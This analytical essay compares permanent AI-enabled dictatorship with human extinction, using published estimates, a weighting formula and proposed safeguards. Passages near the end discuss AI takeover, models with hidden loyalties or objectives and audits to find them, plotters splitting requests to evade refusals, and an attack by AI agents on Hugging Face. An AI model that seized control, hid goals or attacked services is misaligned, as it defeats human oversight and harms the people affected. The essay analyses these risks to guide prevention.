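In Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes had been short-lived by accident or because of something inherent in totalitarianism. Hitler's supposed thousand-year Reich lasted less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China both became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan's chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008) attributes this to some regimes losing wars and others softening under new leaders. Leaders had a reason to loosen their control because they could see that freer countries were doing better. If one totalitarian government ruled the whole world, or every government were totalitarian, nobody would have anything better to compare it with.

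North Korea is a problem for this account. The Kim family has ruled since 1948 and has twice passed power from father to son, even though neighbouring South Korea is far richer and freer. Freer neighbours may be necessary for a regime to soften, but they are clearly not enough.

A national dictatorship could become permanent without ruling the world, but only under special conditions. MacAskill says a country could lock in its institutions indefinitely if it later came to dominate the world or kept a stable share of global power. It could keep that share if defence remained much easier than attack. In the past, castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill thinks advanced technology could make the advantage last, but nobody knows whether it will.

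A dictator who had frozen his country's institutions would have to keep up with other countries. If the rest of the world's economy grew just one percentage point faster a year, its size relative to his would increase 2.7-fold in a century and about 145-fold in five centuries. Its weapons would presumably improve too. Outsiders might still leave him alone because they feared his remaining weapons or did not care enough to act. A national dictatorship with loyal machines could plausibly last for centuries, but it would last much longer only if outsiders remained unable or unwilling to end it.

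Space settlement might make a dictator's territory impossible to conquer. MacAskill thinks star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, so whoever claimed them first could keep them. He estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, at close to the speed of light. Each could carry an AGI and tiny robots that would build an industrial base on arrival.

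If one ruler controlled every space launch, distance would not weaken his rule, because each settlement would have its own copy of the AI enforcing it. But he would struggle to change his instructions afterwards, since a signal takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. If several powers launched spacecraft, dictators and free societies could each keep the regions they settled for ever. Settlement would therefore make any dictatorship that spread to other stars more durable, but a universal one less likely unless somebody already ruled the Earth.

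The country where democracy fails therefore matters a great deal, because a dictator in Zambia or Hungary would depend on foreign suppliers of AI, while one who ruled a country that leads in AI would not. MacAskill thinks that even a small lead in AI might become a decisive advantage if AI sped up its own development. Suppose a country's AI capability doubles in the first year, and each later doubling takes 20 percent less time than the one before. At first, its AI is 1.4 times as capable as that of a rival six months behind. After about four and a half years, it is nearly eight times as capable, although the rival is still six months behind. Shortages of computer chips or electricity could slow the leader down, and spying could help the rival catch up.

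A breakdown in the United States would also leave the outside world without its strongest democracy. Since China is already a closed autocracy, both leading AI countries would then be dictatorships. That would come close to Caplan's world without freer rivals, at least among the countries able to set the terms for everyone else. The two might still compete, or they might leave each other alone under an AI-enforced treaty of the kind MacAskill describes.

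China could also reach the same position by taking a decisive lead in AI, without any democracy breaking down. Counts of democratic breakdowns would not include this case. 80,000 Hours thinks totalitarianism is most likely to shape the long-term future by taking control of one of the most powerful countries and entrenching itself there. Such a regime could influence shared decisions, including who governs space, without conquering other countries.

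### What the published probabilities measure

Few people have put numbers on this, and their numbers measure different things.

| Source | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Caplan, 2008 | 5% | A totalitarian world government emerges within the next 1,000 years and lasts at least 1,000 years |
| Caplan, 2008 | 0.1% | The same, if the number of independent countries does not fall |
| Caplan, 2008 | 25% | The same, if the number of countries falls to one |
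| Garfinkel, 2021 | About 80% | In 1,000 years, a substantially smaller share of people live under democracy, if people still largely govern themselves |
| 80,000 Hours, about 2024 | 0.3% | Over roughly the next century, someone gains a decisive advantage and entrenches their rule |
| MacAskill, 2025 | About a third | How much the variance in the future's value will shrink this century, for any reason |

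MacAskill's figure concerns variance, meaning how widely possible futures differ in value, and is not a probability of dictatorship. He expects variance to shrink this century as events rule out some futures, and he attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. Those causes could include a world dictatorship or a good constitution that lasted.

Caplan's estimate, which he repeated in Econlib (2008), is also easy to misread. The early version of the 80,000 Hours profile described it as a 5 percent risk of "perpetual" totalitarianism, but Caplan required the regime to last only a thousand years, and it could do that without being close to permanent.

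Caplan's conditional estimates differ by a factor of 250 because he thinks so much depends on whether there are rival countries. If he had considered only those two cases, his overall 5 percent would imply about a one in five chance that the world ends up as a single country. He probably also gave some weight to cases in between, such as a few large blocs. He worried that fear of pandemics, climate change or AI would persuade governments to unite and spy on their citizens.

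The early 80,000 Hours profile put the risk much lower than Caplan's 5 percent, but his estimate covers a thousand years. Spread evenly, it would be about 0.5 percent a century, not far from the 0.3 percent that 80,000 Hours later calculated for the next hundred years. The 80,000 Hours estimate may even be the more pessimistic one, because it seems to require a longer-lasting regime than Caplan's does. However, the risk is unlikely to be spread evenly. If advanced AI is the main danger and arrives this century, more of Caplan's 5 percent should fall in the next hundred years than in any later century.

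The 80,000 Hours estimate of about 0.3 percent multiplies three guesses: a 25 percent chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25 percent chance that some leader or group tries it, and a 5 percent chance that they gain a decisive advantage and succeed. The second guess looks low if MacAskill is right that attempts to hold on to power are common throughout history. Raising it to 100 percent would increase the total to about 1.3 percent. The first guess also looks low for anyone who accepts the argument in *AGI and Lock-in* and the forecasts for AGI. Raising it to 90 percent as well would give 4.5 percent.

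The last guess covers two achievements, and the second depends heavily on whether a ruler could trust the AI. The calculation also seems to leave out a case that 80,000 Hours describes on the same page, in which one large country falls under permanent dictatorship but the rest of the world does not. 80,000 Hours may no longer hold the 0.3 percent estimate, since it now ranks extreme power concentration, a broader problem, among the world's most pressing.

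None of these figures gives the chance that a breakdown in a country leading in AI would become permanent. The closest is 80,000 Hours' 5 percent estimate for a ruler who has the technology and tries to use it. That is probably too low for a ruler who already controlled the United States, because they would start much closer to a decisive advantage than the average ruler the estimate covers.

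## How to weigh a lost democracy against human extinction

Suppose the 5 percent guess holds for a country that leads in AI, so that one in twenty breakdowns there would become permanent. How bad such a breakdown is compared with extinction also depends on how much of the future's value the dictatorship would destroy and how much of the world it would cover. Multiplying the three quantities gives a rough weight, and anyone who disagrees with it can see which number to change.

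### The formula

*Extinction weight = q × f × s + T*

Here *q* is the chance that the breakdown becomes permanent, *f* is the share of the future's value lost wherever a permanent dictatorship rules, and *s* is the share of the world's future under its rule. *T* is the temporary harm a dictatorship does before it falls, as a fraction of the loss from extinction.

If you count future generations in full, T is tiny, just as a thousand-year dictatorship is a tiny part of Parfit's billion years. The table therefore leaves T out.

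| Breakdown | q | f | s | q × f × s | How many equal one extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary breakdown in a small country | Close to 0 | 0.5 | Under 0.01 | Close to 0 | Too many to matter |
| Country that keeps a twentieth of the world's future | 5% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.00125 | 800 |
| Country leading in AI, whose ruler would go on to control the world | 5% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.025 | 40 |
| World government already run by obedient AI | 80% | 0.9 | 1 | 0.72 | About 1.4 |

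None of these three inputs is a measurement. Doubling any of them doubles the result, but some are more uncertain than others. The weight in the bottom row is about 29 times the one above it, with a factor of 16 coming from the change in q and only 1.8 from the change in f. Reasonable values of q run from almost 0, for a ruler who has to import his AI, to most of the way to 1, for a world ruler who could verify that his machines were loyal. s can also vary a great deal, because a country with 4 percent of the world's people might end up with 4 percent of the future or all of it. f matters least as long as it stays between about 0.3 and 1, but it can leave that range.

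Greaves suggests counting an event as an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value, and thinks either 50 or 90 percent would be a reasonable threshold. In the table, a breakdown with a weight of 0.72 meets only the lower threshold. One with a weight of 0.025 meets neither, yet only forty such breakdowns would be as bad as extinction.

People living under a dictatorship could also greatly underestimate q. In a case that Greaves calls "secret lock-in", a dictatorship takes over the world and the public reasonably hopes to overthrow it, but only the inner circle knows that its AI has made this impossible. Greaves thinks the catastrophe happens at the takeover, not when people learn the truth.

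### Keeping the weight apart from the probability

The weight measures how bad a breakdown would be if it happened, not how likely it is, so the expected loss is the weight multiplied by the probability. Suppose the coming century holds a 20 percent chance of a breakdown with weight 0.025 and a 0.5 percent chance of one with weight 0.72. The milder breakdown then adds as much expected loss as a 0.5 percent risk of extinction, and the worse one as much as a 0.36 percent risk, so the milder one would deserve slightly more concern.

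The 0.3 percent estimate from about 2024 already covers both the chance that someone gains a decisive advantage and the chance that they entrench their rule. Anyone who uses it should multiply by f and s but not by q, because including q would count the same uncertainty twice. With f at 0.9 and s at 1, the estimate is equivalent to a 0.27 percent risk of extinction.

Even a mild loss can outweigh a risk of extinction if the loss is certain and permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Assadi, gives the example of terrorists with advanced bioweapons who pose a 1 percent risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk but lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, making the future permanently 5 percent worse. Here q is 1, f is 0.05 and s is 1, so the weight is 0.05.

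MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of any such choice into two parts. The first is the change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by the value of the future as it stands. The second is the change in the future's value, multiplied by the new chance of avoiding catastrophe. The world government adds 0.01 through survival and subtracts 0.05 through quality, so it leaves the future 4 percent worse overall.

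### What a permanent dictatorship would be worth

The value of f depends largely on what the ruler wants. MacAskill and Assadi point out that a stable world dictatorship could be anything from the worst possible society to the best, depending on the dictator's goals.

80,000 Hours gives reasons to expect that losing democracy would turn out badly. Unchecked rulers have committed some of history's worst atrocities. The Khmer Rouge, for example, murdered a quarter of all Cambodians. Even a kind dictator would leave almost everyone without political power and would probably allow fewer ways of life. He might also make his own moral blind spots permanent, as would have happened if the Romans or the Victorians had been able to lock in their views.

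The same profile lists some grounds for hope, though its author does not find them compelling. AI might make everyone rich. A ruler who could never lose power would have no practical reason to censor or torture, since autocrats do much of that to protect themselves. Someone might take power reluctantly, to stop others from racing to build unsafe AI. But a secure ruler could still be cruel out of spite or fanaticism.

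MacAskill and Assadi reject a more hopeful argument that economists might offer. People get less and less from each extra thing they buy for themselves, so a ruler with the resources of many star systems would soon run out of personal wants. He could then spend nearly everything on doing good, even if he cared about it only weakly. The argument fails if he wants something without limit, as a collector might always want more stamps. It also fails if his idea of the good is mistaken and he builds endless temples to his god.

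The value of f depends as much on what people think makes a future good as on the ruler's character. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy, free people live at any one time and Earth's environment has recovered. Most people would say this has a large part of the value of the best possible future. If they are right, a rich and gentle dictatorship on Earth might lose only the value of freedom, and f could be about 0.2. But if value keeps growing with the number of good lives, a dictator who never settled other star systems would lose almost all the possible value, and f would be close to 1 however content his subjects were.

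### A low baseline makes f less stable

MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that the future would probably fall far short of its potential even without a dictator. He separates *surviving*, the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, from *flourishing*, the expected quality of the future if we do avoid it. His main illustration puts surviving at 80 percent and flourishing at 10 percent of the best feasible future. Eliminating the risk to survival would then add 2 percent of the best feasible value (20 percent × 10 percent), while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72 percent (80 percent × 90 percent), or 36 times as much. Raising flourishing from 10 to 12.5 percent would add as much value as eliminating the whole risk to survival.

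Most of that 72 percent is unrelated to democracy and includes how people treat digital minds, how they divide space and whether they work out what is worth pursuing. MacAskill says only that the two goals are in the same ballpark, mainly because he considers it unclear how much anyone can do about flourishing. Under his categories, a dictatorship that destroyed nearly all value would count as a failure to survive, and a milder one as a failure to flourish.

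When even a free future would fall far short of the best feasible value, f may depend less on what most dictators are like than on how often the very best and very worst of them take over. This is because f compares the dictatorship with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a free future would reach 10 percent of the best feasible value and a typical dictatorship 1 percent, so f is 0.9. If the dictatorship also has a one in ten chance of an exceptionally good ruler who reaches 50 percent, its expected value rises to 5.9 percent and f drops to 0.41. If that one in ten chance is instead of a sadist who brings the future to minus 50 percent, the expected value is minus 4.1 percent and f is 1.41, which is worse than extinction.

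### What extinction would be worth

How bad extinction would be is just as uncertain. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out and most other mammals did not, there is a more than 50 percent chance that another species would eventually build a civilization on Earth. If none did, he gives alien civilizations about a 50 percent chance of eventually settling our part of space. Together, these estimates imply about a 25 percent chance that nobody would replace us. If the replacements were as good as we would have been, extinction would be about 75 percent less bad than it first appears.

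That would make every permanent dictatorship count four times as much relative to extinction, raising the weight of a breakdown from 0.025 to 0.1. Ten breakdowns would then equal one extinction, rather than forty. The adjustment depends on very rough guesses about evolution and aliens. MacAskill also notes that the events most likely to end intelligent life might make the planet much less habitable for whatever came next.

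*Better Futures* also gives another argument that lowers the value of preventing extinction. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with flourishing at 19 percent and a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with flourishing at 1 percent and a 38 percent risk. Average flourishing across the two cases is 10 percent. But 95 percent of catastrophes happen in the badly run world, so if someone prevents one, that is very probably the world they are in. The future they save has an expected flourishing of only 1.9 percent, about a fifth of the average.

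MacAskill sees no similar discount on work that improves flourishing, but one probably applies to work against dictatorship. A world that came close to permanent dictatorship is unlikely to be well run either, so preventing the dictatorship would also save a future that is worse than average.

### Human rulers and AI rulers

Researchers disagree about whether a human or an AI would be a worse permanent ruler. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough note meant to start a discussion, Tom Davidson leans towards thinking a human would be worse.

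Davidson argues that evolution and everyday life often reward people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour and can watch them much more closely. But we should not compare an average person with an average AI, since neither would seize the world. An AI that did so would be one whose training had failed. Davidson accepts that this makes AI takeover look considerably worse, especially because an AI could have such a wide range of goals. Still, he thinks the failure might lie mainly in the training that makes AI accept human control, and that the AI's other values could survive.

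The kind of person who would seize the world is also much worse than the average person. Davidson expects such people to be unusually self-obsessed and more likely than an AI to hurt others out of sadism or revenge. He thinks an AI capable of taking over would be too intelligent to make certain disastrous mistakes, such as mishandling threats, although a human ruler could also avoid them by taking advice from AI.

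Davidson himself raises the main weakness in his case. AI companies increasingly train their systems on automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness, and an AI shaped mostly by those tasks might use the future for things of no value to people. He called the AI systems of early 2025 humble, cooperative and kind, which is hard to reconcile with the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in 2026.

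Others disagree. A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, recalled that several people there had considered the question before and judged human takeover probably better on average than AI takeover. This disagreement is entirely about f, and we don't need to settle it to make the comparison with extinction, because a human dictator could waste most of the future even if he would be somewhat better than an AI.

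### Counting only people alive today

Many readers will not accept that lives that may never exist should dominate the calculation. Greaves notes that it is controversial whether early extinction would be enormously bad. "Person-affecting" views, roughly the views that what matters is improving people's lives rather than creating more people, may not imply that it would be.

Extinction would still take 320 billion years of life from the 8 billion people alive now, if they have an average of 40 years left. A breakdown that made life 10 to 20 percent worse for 100 million people for 20 years would be equivalent to losing 200 to 400 million years of life, so between 800 and 1,600 such breakdowns would equal one extinction. The 10 to 20 percent is an assumption, and readers who have lived under a brutal regime may think it much too low. A civil war that killed a million people with 40 years left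 each would add another 40 million years.

In the United States, with about 340 million people, the same assumptions give a loss of 0.7 to 1.4 billion years, so one extinction would equal the loss from 235 to 470 breakdowns. This ignores any effects on other countries.

For readers who count only people alive today, a dictatorship that outlasts those people is as bad as a permanent one. A worldwide dictatorship that made the rest of everyone's life 10 to 20 percent worse would have a weight of 0.1 to 0.2, where extinction is 1. At an annual recovery rate of 2 percent, about 45 percent of dictatorships last forty years. The weight therefore depends on how many people the regime rules and how badly it treats them, and not on the chance of true permanence, which is the hardest number to estimate. A worldwide regime that killed as large a share of people as the Khmer Rouge did would be about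 a quarter as bad as extinction from deaths alone. Permanence would matter again if medicine let people alive today live for centuries.

Cost-effectiveness is another way to compare the two. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher Christian Tarsney uses a benchmark of 10,000 additional years of healthy life per $1 million spent on public health in poorer countries. To match that, $1 million spent on preventing the breakdown in a country of 100 million people would have to lower its probability by between one in 40,000 and one in 20,000. The same sum spent on preventing extinction would have to lower its probability by only about one in 32 million. This comparison leaves open whether either reduction is achievable, but someone who cares only about people alive today still has strong reason to worry about extinction.

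*Better Futures* makes the same point with American figures. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million, which implies that Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to cut the chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all by 0.1 percentage points. With a weight of 0.1 to 0.2, the same reduction in the chance of a lifelong worldwide dictatorship would be worth more than $100 billion.

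### Giving priority to suffering

Some people think preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness. Even a moderate version of this view can make a dictatorship worse than extinction. MacAskill personally estimates that bad experiences deserve about four to ten times as much weight as good ones. If good and bad experiences were equally intense, a weight of four would make a future worth nothing overall once a fifth of its experiences were bad. At a weight of ten, the threshold would be one in eleven. A dictatorship with a share of bad experiences above the threshold for the chosen weight would have an f above 1.

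People with a stronger version of the view may doubt that extinction is bad at all. The extinction weight doesn't work for them because it divides by the loss from extinction. If that loss is close to zero, even a modest dictatorship gets an enormous weight, and if extinction would be a gain, the weight turns negative. Greaves suggests that such people need a different benchmark, though they would probably still count a worldwide totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe.

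Temporary suffering could also matter on this scale. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all and then dies, after which life returns to normal. The loss could be as large as extinction's even though the harm was temporary. If a dictator could create trillions of digital people, the temporary harm T might be far from tiny.

Even so, dictatorship may not always be what a suffering-focused reader should fear most. A free civilization that spread across the galaxy could contain more total suffering than a stagnant dictatorship on one planet, because it would contain more beings. MacAskill also expects people to miss chances to create something good more often than they create suffering. He therefore suspects that work to make good futures better usually matters more than work to prevent vast suffering, though he is far from certain.

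### Can anyone estimate effects over millions of years?

Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, examines an objection to the view that our effects on the distant future matter most, which is that we cannot predictably affect that future. He models "exogenous nullifying events", later events that erase the difference an action made. Suppose someone prevents extinction this year. The good they did would not last if a different catastrophe killed everyone next century, or if another species would have taken our place had we died out.

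A simplified version of this idea avoids the yes-or-no question of whether a dictatorship is permanent. Let *e* be the yearly chance that something else ends humanity's future and *d* the yearly chance that the dictatorship falls. Extinction takes away the years we would otherwise have had, which average 1/e. The dictatorship does harm until it falls or humanity ends anyway, which takes 1/(e + d) years on average. The second duration divided by the first, e/(e + d), replaces q and already includes the temporary harm.

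| Yearly chance that something else ends humanity's future (e) | Yearly chance that the dictatorship falls (d) | Replacement for q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 9% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 50% |
| One in a million | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| One in a million | One in a million | 50% |

Pessimists about extinction should therefore give dictatorship more weight. If humanity can expect only about 500 more years, a regime that lasts for centuries takes up much of that time, whereas it would take up a tiny fraction of a million years. This calculation assumes that every year is equally valuable. If civilization keeps growing, later years are worth more, and a dictatorship that falls early matters even less compared with extinction.

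The philosopher David Thorstad raises a related objection to longtermist calculations. If the risk of extinction stays high century after century, surviving this century gains us only a short future, so the value of survival is no longer astronomical. If that risk were 0.2 percent a year, a worldwide dictatorship that halved the value of life for fifty years would be about 5 percent as bad as extinction. That is twice the weight of 0.025 in the earlier example, and it assumes no chance that the dictatorship becomes permanent.

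The usual reply is that we live in a "time of perils". According to *Charting the precipice*, many people who worry about AI think the risk is unusually high now but would fall sharply once we had aligned AI, because it would deal with the other threats and let people settle beyond Earth. If so, e would become very small and the long future would be worth protecting again. But aligned AI might lower d too, by making a dictator's police and army perfectly loyal. The weight of a dictatorship then depends on which of the two falls further.

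Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks strong for people who simply maximize expected value, but that on some plausible assumptions it depends on minuscule chances of astronomical benefits. He calls acting on such chances "Pascalian fanaticism", after Pascal's argument for betting on God. This objection applies to work on both extinction and dictatorship, because one person's work has only a tiny chance of preventing either, even if the event itself is not that unlikely. The objection is a reason to give more weight to people alive today, for whom extinction remains much worse than any ordinary democratic breakdown.

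### Who gives the two similar weight

Writers who treat lost freedom as comparable to extinction mean a lasting loss, and none of them makes that claim about an ordinary national breakdown. MacAskill and Assadi think some kind of lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. They want altruists to work on any challenge where our decisions could change the future's expected value by at least 0.1 percent. A breakdown with a weight of 0.025 would meet that threshold if we could change its probability by four percentage points. 80,000 Hours is concerned about extreme power concentration, but it ranks takeover by power-seeking AI first.

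Bostrom's "Maxipok" rule of thumb is to maximize the chance of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Under this rule, preventing a permanent dictatorship counts if the dictatorship would ruin the future, but not if it would only make the future worse. Bostrom justifies this by arguing that futures may divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, partly because any decent civilization might move towards the best path over time. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this because a dictator could learn what is good and not care. They also expect rival groups to divide up space, so some regions could be excellent and others worthless. The disagreement is over f and s, particularly how often their values fall between 0 and 1.

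Other sceptics doubt q because they think the effects of everything short of extinction, including dictatorship, eventually fade. MacAskill and Assadi reply that the same reasoning would apply to an AI takeover, which probably would not end civilization either, since the AI would build its own. Anyone who thinks a takeover would still be a disaster must believe that one kind of civilization can be predictably worse than another for a very long time, and a permanent dictatorship could be worse in the same way.

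That reply answers the claim that nothing short of extinction lasts, but not the weaker claim that dictatorships are easier to undo than extinction. In a comment on *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism (Tarsney, 2020)*, an earlier version of the paper, a reader called MichaelA said that Tarsney's model had persuaded him to give slightly less priority to existential risks other than extinction. The formula supports the same conclusion, because extinction has no equivalent of d. Nobody would be left to reverse it.

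## What this means for where AI risk work puts its effort

How much extra effort a risk deserves depends on its probability multiplied by its extinction weight and by the share of the risk that the extra effort would remove. That share can reverse the ranking based on probability and extinction weight alone, because a small field often has easier work left than a large one.

Suppose AI systems that escape human control have a 2 percent chance of causing extinction this century. If democratic breakdown in a country leading in AI has the same invented 20 percent chance and weight of 0.025 as before, it counts as much as a 0.5 percent chance of extinction, or a quarter of the risk from losing control.

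Suppose a funder can pay for 100 more people. According to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, about 1,000 people already work on AI alignment and control, which aim to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend and to contain them if they don't. 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people working on AI-enabled power concentration, taken here as 50. Extra people usually achieve less as a field grows. A simple way to model this is to assume that each doubling of a field removes the same share of its risk, here 5 percent.

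| Where the 100 people go | Risk, as a chance of extinction | People already there | Share of risk removed | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping control of AI | 2% | 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.014 |
| Breakdown, counting only AI specialists | 0.5% | 50 | 7.9% | 0.040 |
| Breakdown, counting everyone who defends that country's democracy | 0.5% | 10,000 | 0.07% | 0.0004 |

If the field includes only AI specialists, the hundred people triple its size and do nearly three times as much good as they would in alignment, even though the risk they work on is a quarter as large. If it also includes election lawyers, investigative reporters and campaigners, the hundred people do about 1/38 as much good as in alignment, assuming there are 10,000 of these other workers, which is probably too low.

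The right comparison depends on what the new people would do. Someone who joins a voting-rights group adds a little to a crowded field. Testing AI systems for hidden loyalties is work that election lawyers don't do, but it addresses only part of the risk. If specialists could affect only a quarter of the risk, the gain from their work would fall to 0.010 points, slightly below the gain from alignment.

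The model also overrates tiny fields, because it assumes that the first people to work on a problem know what to do. 80,000 Hours says so few people have tried to prevent AI-enabled power concentration that nobody knows what works. It also warns that careless work could backfire by giving ambitious people ideas or convincing rivals to seize power before someone else does. For now it advises most people to keep the problem in mind rather than work on it directly, but thinks working on it is probably the best option for those well placed to help.

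### Money and people

Democracy support has far more money than work on AI-enabled power concentration, even after the Trump administration cancelled most of the programmes of USAID, the main American aid agency, in 2025 and then closed it. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public grant programme on AI-enabled power concentration, worth $4 million, though more private money was available. Democracy support received more than $10 billion in 2015. Even if it had since fallen by 90%, one year of it would still be more than 250 times the size of that programme.

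The two sums fund different work. International democracy support pays for election monitors, independent media and civic groups, mostly in poorer countries. It does little to protect democracy in the United States, and almost none of it goes towards deciding whom military robots should obey. So the AI problem could remain neglected even if governments restored every cancelled grant.

The cuts strengthen the case for ordinary democracy support among people who care mainly about those alive today. When a large funder leaves, some of its best projects lose their money, and a new donor can fund those first. A donor who counts future generations in full would find this less persuasive, because they would give a breakdown in a small country close to zero weight.

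AI risk also gets little attention compared with more familiar problems. According to 80,000 Hours, fewer than 10,000 people worldwide work on reducing the most serious risks from AI, and efforts to prevent engineered pandemics receive $1 billion to $2 billion a year. AI-enabled power concentration gets even less attention.

### Could a breakdown make extinction more likely?

Even a breakdown that is certain to end could raise the risk of extinction by making other catastrophes more likely while it lasted. Ord calls anything that raises existential risk in this way a *risk factor*, and his leading example is war between great powers. If a breakdown in the United States raised the chance of extinction from 2 to 3 percent, the breakdown's weight would rise from 0.025 to 0.035.

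The best evidence for such an effect concerns war. In his research review *Is Democracy a Cause of Peace?* (2017), the political scientist Dan Reiter concluded that established democracies rarely or never fight one another, and that their political systems are a large part of the reason. In a survey experiment, Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks (2013) asked people in the United States and the United Kingdom whether they would support attacking a country that was developing nuclear weapons. Support was roughly 20 to 40 percent lower among those told that the country was a democracy.

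But this peace exists only between democracies, and the two countries most likely to fight over AI are the United States and China. China is already a closed autocracy, so an American breakdown would not end a democratic peace between them, though it might endanger the peace between the United States and its democratic allies. Two autocracies are not obviously safer than a mixed pair, since the Soviet Union and China fought on their border in 1969, when both had nuclear weapons.

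Democracies also seem better at finding out about dangers. Several, including Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, publish national risk assessments that cover some global catastrophes. New Zealand once kept its assessment secret, and after it became public, critics could point out what it had missed. Autocracies can more easily hide their own dangerous work. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then expanded a secret programme to make them. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than sixty people, officials blamed contaminated meat.

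Autocracies can sometimes act faster than democracies. In January 2020 China sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, and it kept covid deaths low for almost three years, which few democracies managed. But Wuhan's police had earlier reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about the new disease, which probably delayed the response. An autocrat could stop a dangerous AI project with an order, but if the project were his own, nobody could make him stop it.

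Democracy has not prevented dangerous races either. The United States built the first atomic bomb without telling its citizens or most of Congress, and its companies now compete to build the most capable AI. Voters might restrain such a race if they understood it, but so far they have not.

Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues make a different argument in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026). Making each AI system safe works only if some institution can decide what "safe" means and hold developers to it, and they worry that AI could weaken those institutions. For example, an agency that invites public comments on a proposed rule may treat long, well-argued letters as a sign that people care. Once anyone can produce such letters in seconds with AI, the agency can misjudge public opinion even if every letter comes from a real citizen.

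A democratic breakdown in a leading country would probably raise the risk of extinction somewhat, mainly by removing people who could object to a reckless AI project. Nobody has a good estimate of how much, so it is better to add this indirect effect to the weight a breakdown already gets than to treat it as the main reason to prevent one.

### One AI project or many?

Some policies that would help people keep control of AI could also help someone seize power with it.

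| Policy | How it could help keep AI under control | How it could affect a seizure of power |
|---|---|---|
| One central AI project | No domestic rivals, more money for safety, better protection against theft | Easier, since a few people control the best AI and no outsider has the skill to audit it |
| Emergency power to halt AI development | Officials can stop a dangerous project quickly | Easier, since a president could shut down everyone's AI but his own |
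| Monitoring of large computing centres | Developers cannot easily train dangerous systems in secret | Easier, since the monitors know where every rival's computers are |
| Strong AI spread among many developers | Little help, since rivals may skimp on safety and terrorists may gain access | Harder, since others can match or expose a plotter |

Suppose a central project would cut the risk of extinction from 2 to 1.5 percent. If a seizure of power has a weight of 0.025, the project does more good than harm unless it makes a seizure at least 20 percentage points more likely. If the weight is 0.72, as for a world government run by obedient AI, an increase of 0.7 points would cancel the benefit. The higher weight may be closer to the truth here, because a central project would give its leader a long lead and so make a dictatorship more likely to last.

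The safety benefit of a single American project is uncertain too, because it would still have Chinese competitors. 80,000 Hours also notes that the struggle to reach a monopoly could make powerful people more willing to take risks, even if a monopoly would be safer once it existed.

Forethought recommends avoiding a central project unless other risks make it necessary. If governments create one, Forethought recommends that legislators, courts and preferably allied countries oversee it, and that several companies sell access to its systems. In her interview with Qureshi, Hadshar prefers a model based on Intelsat, the international organization founded in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Under this model, an international body would set the terms and hire several competing AI developers.

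Dispersal can be selective. Forethought proposes widely sharing AI that is good at strategy, since most people could use it safely and a monopoly on it would be dangerous. It would give hacking tools first to the people who protect important systems, and let several government bodies oversee weapons research without sharing the results. This would avoid some of the conflict, but only while these abilities stay separate, and a model that is good at programming is often good at hacking as well.

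### Four safeguards and how they could fail

*Rules for government use* would try to prevent any one person from commanding enough AI to stage a coup. Officers could each control a small group of military machines, so that a general would have to go through human subordinates to command a large force. Alternatively, large groups of machines could require approval from several officials before acting, perhaps with a court able to veto the order. Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to respond to any domestic uprising.

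Such rules are weakest in an emergency, when a leader can say there is no time for several signatures. They could also fail to cover machines that nobody classed as weapons, such as warehouse robots that someone could quickly reprogram. A government can also rewrite its own rules. Contracts are harder to change because the supplier has to agree, although a government can look for another supplier.

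*AI that follows the law*, not a particular person, would refuse an illegal order from anyone, including a president. This safeguard fails if the president and the courts disagree about what is legal. Some dangerous acts, such as building a hidden loyalty into a company's own model, may be legal, so developers would need to prohibit them separately. A plotter could also split the work into requests that each look innocent. Forethought therefore wants developers to keep logs and look for patterns across many conversations, in addition to training models to refuse.

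*Audits for hidden loyalties* check whether a model has goals that its behaviour does not reveal. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the model's internal workings and training data. Forethought wants auditors to see the training code and its history as well. It also suggests storing a digital fingerprint of each finished model, so that anyone can check later whether someone has changed it.

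A fingerprint cannot show whether an AI already had a loyalty when the developer took the fingerprint. The Anthropic exercise was also easier than a real case, because the auditors knew there was something to find and the people who hid it were not trying to take over a country. Audits would also fail against a company far ahead of its auditors. Within those limits, audits could reveal both goals that an AI acquired by accident and loyalties that someone put there. They reduce the risk of losing control and the risk of a coup, so people who disagree about which is worse can support them.

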